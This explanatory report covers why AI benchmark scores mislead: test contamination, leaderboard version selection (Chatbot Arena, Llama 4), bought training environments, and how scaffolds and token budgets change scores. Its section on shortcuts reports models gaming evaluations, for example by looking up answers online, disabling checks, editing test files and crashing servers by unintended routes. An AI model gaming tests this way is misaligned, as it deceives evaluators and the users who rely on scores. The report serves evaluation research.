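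Some of the smaller changes are due to chance, since the difference between a model's two scores has a standard error of up to 2 points. The protocol also affects the size and direction of the change. With a different prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct's score fell by 2.3 points instead of 6.2. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter maths model scored only 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and did 3 points better on GSM1k. With the other prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 6.4 points lower on GSM1k. The grader marks answers in an unexpected format as wrong, so the model's scores with the standard prompt probably understated its ability. Math-Shepherd's score fell by about 7 points with either prompt.

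To test whether leaked questions had caused the drops in score, the researchers measured how likely models were to generate the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score dropped a lot even though it assigned the test a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores dropped very little, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained on similar problems or used benchmark scores to choose which version to release.

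The paper offers two explanations for the leading models' good results. The developers may have kept the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that seeing the problems beforehand made no difference. The paper favours the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no gap between its scores on the original and fresh questions, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. By this reasoning, leaked questions should matter most on tests that models still find hard.

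### SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test for coding agents, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark were responsible. Its engineers reviewed 138 difficult tasks and found flaws in most of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention.

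These flaws increase the advantage a model gets from leaks. A model that has memorized the human fix can pass a task that a better programmer would fail without it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Without such knowledge, GPT-5.2 might have failed all 31 tasks, which would have lowered its score by 6.2 points.

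OpenAI then checked whether its own and other companies' models had memorized the tasks. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests, and let it prompt another model for up to 15 turns. A separate model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another task, including line numbers, when given little more than the task's ID.

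This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not measure how much that raised their scores. To measure that, someone would have to collect newer bugs from the same 12 projects, check that they were equally difficult and run the same models on them. OpenAI instead stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. When OpenAI questioned models the same way about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI also called for more privately written tests, while other evaluators regularly replace their questions.

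### Public and non-public tests of the same models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), used both public and non-public tests to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model. Judging by the results that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, put it about eight months behind. Some of CAISI's results were:

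| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (software) | Non-public | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | From a public platform | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |

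The four models ranked in the same order on both software tests, but DeepSeek trailed Claude Opus by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench. PortBench is not a re-test of SWE-bench, because its tasks are to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. A model can be worse at that than at fixing bugs, so the extra 11 points may not be due to leaked or heavily practised questions.

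SWE-bench Verified may also understate the gap between strong models. If models can hardly solve the flawed 16% of its tasks, then scores of 79% and 74% correspond to about 94% and 89% of the sound tasks. Both models are therefore close to the maximum score, and a harder test would widen the gap between them even if neither score were inflated.

The hacking results also suggest that secrecy isn't the whole explanation. CAISI built the hacking benchmark from challenges on a public platform, yet DeepSeek trailed Claude Opus by 14 points. DeepSeek was ahead of Opus on public mathematics, so it may have been stronger at mathematics than at long tasks with tools. CAISI had also mixed public and private benchmarks in an earlier evaluation of three DeepSeek models, according to NIST, its parent agency. To separate the effect of secrecy from that of subject matter, CAISI would need a public and a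 private test of the same kind.

### The case for rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that for many purposes people only need to know which model is better, and that inflated scores can still show this. If every score is 10 points too high, for example, the best model still comes first. Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that researchers overfit to them and that scores do not carry over from one dataset to another. But rankings often do carry over, and he regards them as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

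Model rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with those on ImageNet, which in turn agree with rankings on many other datasets. Mania and colleagues add that a new test set for MNIST, a classic dataset of handwritten digits, showed no overfitting. The most demanding check is *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it, with arbitrary classes and noisy images from the web. Researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

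But the ImageNot experiment compares model designs, each trained from scratch on the same images. A customer choosing between two language models is comparing finished models, which their developers trained on different data. Hardt sees this difference in training data as a threat to rankings, because a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test". Math-Shepherd's fall from 12th to 20th on fresh maths problems is what one would expect if such cramming had inflated its original rank.

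Hardt also finds that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order of the top models, as adding a minor candidate can change the result of an election. Hardt concludes that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to these benchmarks for language models.

The train-before-test study by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt showed that separate tasks often rank models differently too. Zhang (2026), the study's first author, warns that someone who chose a model by its MMLU score might have chosen another by ARC-Challenge. The rankings agreed much more once every model had the same training before the test, so Hardt's argument may still hold for how well models can learn a task, if not for how well they do it on release.

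Rankings are also easier to reproduce when the models' scores are far apart. The classifiers in the ImageNet re-test spanned a decade of research and scored between about 21% and 83% on the old images. Models released by different companies in the same month may be 1 point apart. Suppose one model is truly 1 point better than another, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of questions. On a fresh set of 500 questions, the worse model will score higher about a quarter of the time, even with no overfitting. A fixed test of that size can therefore be a good guide to which models are in the leading group without reliably showing which of them is best.

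### Fitting to a whole type of task

Re-tests detect fitting to particular questions. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of school maths problems should do about equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k, because the practice helps with both. Spiesberger and colleagues found that models trained on reworded questions also did better on untouched questions from the same benchmark. A re-test would show no fall in either case, however little the training had helped with other kinds of work.

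In a small example from *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, models ranked consistently on GSM8K and a set of altered GSM8K problems, so re-testing with such problems would have confirmed the ranking. Their order on MathQA, another collection of maths word problems, was noticeably different until the researchers gave every model extra training on each task.

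Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the newer models' lead on GSM8K by giving every model the same practice. Re-testing the models on newly written problems of the same kind instead would probably have left the lead in place.

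## What developers and leaderboards have been observed to do

Re-tests can reveal an inflated score, but not what the developer did to inflate it. Companies have described some of their practices, outsiders have inferred others from public data, and a few accusations rest on a single press report or less. The best-studied case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that has no fixed list of questions.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

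A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i such that

P(i beats j) = π_i/(π_i + π_j).

The published score is a logarithm of this strength. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

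In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of about 2 million of these comparisons to examine 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed a Cohere model less often than proprietary ones.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, reported that a developer could enter several unreleased versions of a model under aliases, see the scores privately and publish only the best. To estimate how often this happened, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and worked out who owned the anonymous models. They attributed 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They also found 16 Meta versions on the site's image leaderboard, for a total of 43. They found no private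 versions from academic laboratories.

Publishing the best of several scores rewards luck even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering one Cohere model twice. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. The intervals do overlap, but a developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from the noise. The intervals are roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high. LMArena estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as visitors cast new votes on the released model.

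A developer can gain more by picking the best of several versions when the versions really differ. Two Cohere candidates, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so it was probably not all luck, and new votes would not remove the real part. The study's simulation is less useful, because the gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replies that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues could not see Meta's private scores, so they could not measure what Meta gained.

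LMArena regards pre-release testing as a service that helps developers find their best model. If the testing also helps them fit their models to the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing," its team wrote in a statement quoted by The Decoder. This defence is reasonable as long as the Arena's visitors want what other users want, which Singh and colleagues doubt. The site limits requests to 12,000 characters, and its visitors tend to be software developers who like puzzles. One published sample of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about Star Trek but none about Chaucer.

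### Training on the Arena's questions

Testing a model on the Arena also gives its developer visitors' questions. A company that serves its model through its own API receives every question put to it, while one whose model runs elsewhere can request only 20% of the data. When Singh and colleagues tested three versions of a model instead of one, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

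Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. LMArena countered that open models account for 40.9%. The estimate by Singh and colleagues rises to 38.6% when it includes fully open-source models, which they count separately at 8.9%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, against a maximum of 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors better answers. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

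Old questions are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January, and 9% when near-copies are included. To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena visitors, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B:

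| Share of Arena data | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objects that a fixed set of questions scored by an automatic judge is not the same as its live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for models trained to do well on one of the two.

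The experiment shows that Arena data helps with Arena questions. Singh and colleagues also conclude that the gains do not generalise, because MMLU scores did not improve. But MMLU tests factual knowledge, and a model can become a much better conversational assistant without learning more of those facts. A fairer test would have used requests from people who never visit the Arena.

### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena (launch text reproduced in Willison, 2025). People who downloaded Maverick got a different model. In a statement also quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.

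LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, Llama 4 gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version of Maverick ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

Both companies' statements support this much, which makes it an unusually well-documented case of a developer fitting a model to a leaderboard. For the rest of Llama 4's scores, the evidence is the word of one insider, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports. A company can inflate a table of results this way without training on any test. If one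 version scores 80% on mathematics and 60% on coding, and another scores the reverse, a table of the best results shows 80% on both, though neither version scores 80% on both.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions a further allegation that Meta planted reworded test questions in the training data, but offers no proof.

### The Arena's rules since then

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised changes. The site now calls itself Arena, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out its rules as of April 2026. They adopt only some of what the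 study's authors had asked for:

| Proposal by Singh and colleagues | Rule at Arena in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Only the developer sees the scores of unreleased versions |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several versions allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas |
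| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Roughly equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List all retired models | Public list |

When Arena has tested a model anonymously, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. This largely corrects for developers choosing a version that scored well by luck, because the new votes are independent of the ones they used to choose it. Developers can still tune models to the voters' taste, and Arena continues to give them conversations from private tests to help them improve their models.

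Meta's substitution would be harder to repeat because a company that wants a score before its model is public must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. Arena removes the score if they turn out to differ.

### Choosing versions and comparisons by benchmark

When developers compare model versions internally, outsiders know only what they disclose. The Olmo 3 team documented which benchmarks guided its choice of training data. Singh and colleagues report from experience that, in the last stage of development, a company usually has several candidates that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks. They say a clear lead on an arena-style leaderboard can decide which one it releases.

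Some practices are visible in companies' own publications, and Leech and colleagues collected examples from before 2025. When Google launched Gemini, it let the model answer each GSM8K problem 32 times and take a majority vote, then compared the result with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without voting. Anthropic compared Claude 3 with GPT-4 although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available. Google also measured the possible effect of a leak, finding that Gemini 1.0 Ultra's score on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after a single exposure to the test. These publications don't establish whether the companies meant to mislead anyone.

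The evidence about xAI is weaker. According to the website AI CERTs, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors on a Scale AI platform had worked to raise the rank of xAI's Grok on a coding leaderboard. They allegedly supplied prompts resembling those of WebDev Arena, where visitors vote on web pages built by models. LMArena's chief executive called such work normal model development. That is probably true, and a common practice affects the meaning of scores more than a rare case of fraud would.

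### Buying tasks that resemble benchmarks

Developers also buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model practices tasks and an automatic grader scores it. Barber and Denain gathered answers for an Epoch AI newsletter from 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build these environments. One of their standard examples is a bug-fixing task like those in SWE-bench Verified.

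Most interviewees who discussed prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000. An employee of one supplier estimated that customers ask for environments for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, a thousand times as many as SWE-bench Verified has.

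Suppliers of training data and environments advertise their products' connection to benchmarks. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* offers software tasks "compatible with SWE-bench out of the box" and a set of environments named after Toolathlon, a public benchmark of long office tasks. Surge lets approved laboratories train on a full dataset and pay only if it "moves the metrics that matter". Scale AI reports that open models trained in its environments improved on "the corresponding public benchmarks". These statements are good evidence of what is for sale, but not of what any particular laboratory bought.

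Two experiments by Surge AI suggest that the benefit of a training environment extends beyond the benchmark it is named after. In the first, Surge AI trained a Qwen model on the Toolathlon environments without using the benchmark itself. The model gained 17.3 points on unseen tasks from the same environments, 9.6 on Toolathlon, and 5.3 and 3.5 on two other benchmarks of tool use. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) reports that the open model GLM 4.6 gained 6.8 points on Toolathlon after training in a simulated customer-support company. That is more than two-thirds of the Qwen model's gain, from an environment with no special link to Toolathlon. However, the two experiments used different models, and all of the tests involve using software tools. Neither experiment measured whether the models became more useful to a business.

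Developers may be aiming at the large market for coding rather than at the benchmarks. One supplier told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on what is both valuable and easy to quantify. Another had seen coding environments move away from SWE-bench-style tasks towards the tools that programmers use at work, such as issue trackers. Ilya Sutskever is less optimistic about how far such training carries over. In the interview with Patel, he compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and then has a worse career than a talented one who practised for 100.

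### Models that take shortcuts

Scores can also lose meaning when a model cheats during the test. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published a report on a search of the centre's old test records for cheating. They count a solution as cheating if the model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. For example, the model may find the answer somewhere it should not have access to, or satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task.

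CAISI had language models read the records and flag suspicious solutions, and people then checked every successful case. The counts are lower bounds, since the software may have missed some:

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Models that succeeded | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Finding the answer online | GPT-5 (3 times), o3 (once) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Reading a newer version of the code | o3 (2 tasks) | 0.1% |
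| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Disabling checks or writing code only for the tests | o4-mini (5 tasks) | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks, CAISI's internal version) | Crashing the server without using the intended flaw | Five models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o | 4.8% |

Models differed in ways the averages don't show. o4-mini took all five shortcuts in the third row, which raised its score by one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks.

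CAISI also reports that failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried at least once to guess the secret text that solves a Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited the test files, with o4-mini doing so most often, eight times. These edits gained them nothing because the grader restores the original files before scoring. The low success rates are therefore partly due to good test design, as well as to the models' honesty. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, whose result CAISI cites in its *Background*, built versions of benchmarks that no model could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more.

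CAISI does not try to determine whether a model broke the rules knowingly, because this distorts the score equally either way. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks as intended and finds shortcuts for a tenth of the rest. It scores 64% and beats model B, which solves 62% without shortcuts. A customer whose software doesn't allow such shortcuts would be better off with B.

A developer can make a model more likely to exploit a benchmark's loopholes without intending to, and without having looked at the benchmark. If it releases whichever version scores highest, a version that is good at finding loopholes is more likely to be chosen. If its training tasks contain similar loopholes, reinforcement learning rewards the shortcuts directly. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such shortcuts as the most important quality of an environment, so developers know about the problem and pay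 to reduce it.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators read the records of each test, with help from AI reviewers that have been given the intended solutions. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and lets models in hacking tests install software but visit only approved websites. It also recommends hidden checks that models cannot prepare for and clear rules that evaluators enforce. For instance, the instructions for CVE-Bench now say that an attempt fails if the model crashes the server without using the specified flaw.

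These repairs have drawbacks. Programmers use the internet at work, so an offline test may understate what a model can do. Each repair also changes the protocol, which makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. CAISI discovered during its review that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It learned this from other evaluators' published records, because the benchmark's documentation had not clearly specified a setting. CAISI therefore wants benchmark designers to state which tools and permissions a model should have, and evaluators to publish at least some of their records.

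### Versions that nobody reports

Outsiders could count Meta's 27 model versions only because Meta tested them on a public website. Tests on a company's own computers leave no public record, and most benchmarks allow them. Leech and colleagues list 44 questionable practices, but they stress that the list shows what can happen, not how often it does.

No one can observe the model a company would have built without the benchmark. A lab that buys thousands of bug-fixing tasks may want a high SWE-bench score, a better product for programmers, or both, and its purchases would look the same in each case. Interviews can reveal what staff intended, but even the staff may not know what they would have done without the test.

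The company knows how many versions of a model it tested and could publish that number next to the score. Without it, readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from the luck of picking the best of many versions.

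## Fixed elicitation: studies of how the method of asking changes the score

Evaluators who run a test themselves must choose an elicitation method, which is how they get each model to show what it can do. They can fix the method, giving every model the same prompt, scaffold, number of attempts and budget, or look for the one that suits each model best. In studies from 2025 and 2026, changing the method moved the same model's score by anywhere from less than 1 point to more than 20.

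### Why evaluators pin the method

Evaluators fix the method of asking mainly so that scores can be compared. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for computer security, describes a protocol frozen before testing began. On the Cybench hacking puzzles, the model got one attempt, at most five steps and no extended thinking. Success rises with the computing power a model may use, so the paper argues that a score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". For the same reason, it argues against comparing the best of several long attempts with a single short one.

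Fixing the elicitation method also lets other laboratories repeat a test, and it prevents an evaluator from spending a month on one company's model and an afternoon on its rival's. If a score has legal consequences, a company needs to know in advance how the regulator will measure it.

A fixed method can understate the ability of a model that needs a different one, such as a model that would solve a long problem if it had more tokens. It can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer has practised with that exact prompt and scaffold. Overstatement does the most harm on a leaderboard, and understatement does the most harm when scores are checked against a safety limit, because it makes a capable model look safe.

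### Prompts and scaffolds

Rewording the prompt had a fairly small effect in the tests by Song and colleagues. They still conclude that capability is "not a protocol-free constant". They publish a stability grade beside each average score, from AAA for the steadiest quarter of models to BBB for the least steady.

The effect of the scaffold varies much more. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks, using three scaffolds. One scaffold offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds, while the other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, so their scores could not differ much. Their token use varied more. Kimi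 K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. A gap like this may reflect more than better elicitation. While repairing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues caught a leading model copying the human fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had solved. When they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

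In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web searches and file reading. Each model had three attempts per question. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, while GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points. Opus gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than the two weaker Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

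A software fault interrupted many of the Opus runs, and if the interrupted runs count as failures, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 14. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

In very small studies, noise can look like a scaffold effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold changed one model's total by 4 tasks, but repeating another model's run with identical settings changed its total by 2.

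Developers usually report higher scores than outsiders can reproduce. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent scaffolds, puts the difference at 2 to 4 points on SWE-bench Verified. For example, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 77.6% with the best open scaffold. The survey attributes the difference to the developers' scaffolds and extra computing power, but outsiders cannot check this without the same set-up.

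A developer's scaffold does not always help, however. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. When METR resampled its data, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples, so neither had a clear advantage. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of samples. METR's preliminary data also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with the simpler of METR's two scaffolds and GPT-5 with the more elaborate one. If so, testing every model with the same one of these scaffolds would favour one company's model.

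### Attempts and token budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of budgets and repeated attempts while holding the scaffold constant. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. In each run, a model could submit up to 999 answers. It received feedback on whether each answer was correct in half of the runs, and none in the rest.

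The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The two kinds of gain overlap, so they do not add up.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised to | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
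| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two coding benchmarks are small partly because the usual token limits are already high. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%.

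A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last answer, which is closer to what a user would get, lowered the results on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right, compared with 9 when it wasn't. Few users can give a model that feedback, although a programmer with good unit tests comes close.

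Token budgets also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. Agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute and millions on tasks that take an hour, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at 80% reliability, from about 2 hours to about 14. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

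The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's set would take a person 12 hours. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit to compare results over time. Without the limit, AISI says, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. The limit therefore partly makes up for a test that has become too easy.

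A larger token budget does not always raise the score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget gave one anonymous model almost no gain on Cybench. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Cybench scores rose with spending, but the pattern was less consistent on a defensive task that involved investigating attacks from security records. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on that task while spending less than some other models. Agents on the task often kept spending on searches after they had missed the crucial evidence.

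The same increase in reasoning budget can also help one model much more than another. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), raising the budget from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on 161 tasks from 32.3% to 55.9%, but GPT-5.4's only from 57.8% to 60.2%. This reduced GPT-5.4's lead from about 26 points to about 4.

### Whether models keep their order

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined how well rankings survive a change of scaffold, using about 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks. They distinguish two things that a leaderboard might rank, the complete system of model plus scaffold, and the model alone. For the model alone, reliability with n tasks and s scaffolds is

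V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n + V_MS/s + V_E/(ns)).

V_M is the variance in ability between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_MT is the variance from particular models suiting particular tasks, V_MS is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and V_E is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means that all the observed differences between models would persist under new tasks and scaffolds.

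Adding tasks does not reduce V_MS/s. If V_MS is as large as V_M and the evaluator uses one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, however many tasks the evaluator uses. With four scaffolds, the maximum rises to 0.8.

Across the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied most closely, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability for models alone by at most 0.10. The estimates of how well scaffolds agree on a ranking are rough, because most of these benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds and the rest had three. For one web-browsing benchmark, the estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

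Rankings can be much more stable than that. Putting the variances that Dan and colleagues report for their 642 programming tasks into the formula gives a reliability of about 0.85 with a single scaffold. That estimate is based on only three models, one of them clearly weaker than the others. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which the order of the systems stayed stable while their scores became harder to predict.

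### A worked example of a reversal

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on a large set of programming tasks. The fixed method is a plain scaffold with one attempt and 1 million tokens. Developer A has trained its model with that scaffold for months, while Developer B has trained its model to work with its own tool, which plans, runs tests and starts again when it gets stuck.

| Method | Model A | Model B |
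|---|---|---|
| Pinned scaffold | 74% | 65% |
| Another plain scaffold, same budget | 66% | 68% |
| Each developer's best method | 76% | 80% |

A leads by 9 points on the pinned test, but B leads by 4 with the best methods, because the pinned score understates B by 15 points and A by only 2. The pinned scaffold also favors A, whose score falls by 8 points when the evaluator switches to an equally simple one (middle row). Adding tasks would make the estimate of the 9-point lead more precise without correcting this bias.

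Suppose the same test measures a dangerous skill, and a rule forbids the release of any model that scores above 78%. Under the fixed method, neither model exceeds the limit, and B looks much safer. With the best methods, only B exceeds it.

The best-effort comparison can also mislead. If B needs 20 million tokens per task to reach 80% and A needs 2 million to reach 76%, a customer with a small budget may be better off with A. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to plot each model's score against its token budget and compare models at equal budgets. This would show the budget at which B overtakes A, but the scaffold would still affect both curves.

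### What rules and safety frameworks ask for

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the Act offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain. The requirements to be standardised and state of the art also conflict over time, because a protocol that stays the same for years will fall behind the best elicitation methods.

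The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, leans towards best-effort elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the Code as calling for "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimize under-elicitation". These methods should match both what potential misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. The summary mentions computing budgets, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as things to adapt, but prescribes no settings for them.

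The European Commission can also evaluate models itself, so it can check a developer's claim to have made its best effort. A regulation in force since August 2026 covers the Commission's access to models and its appointment of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

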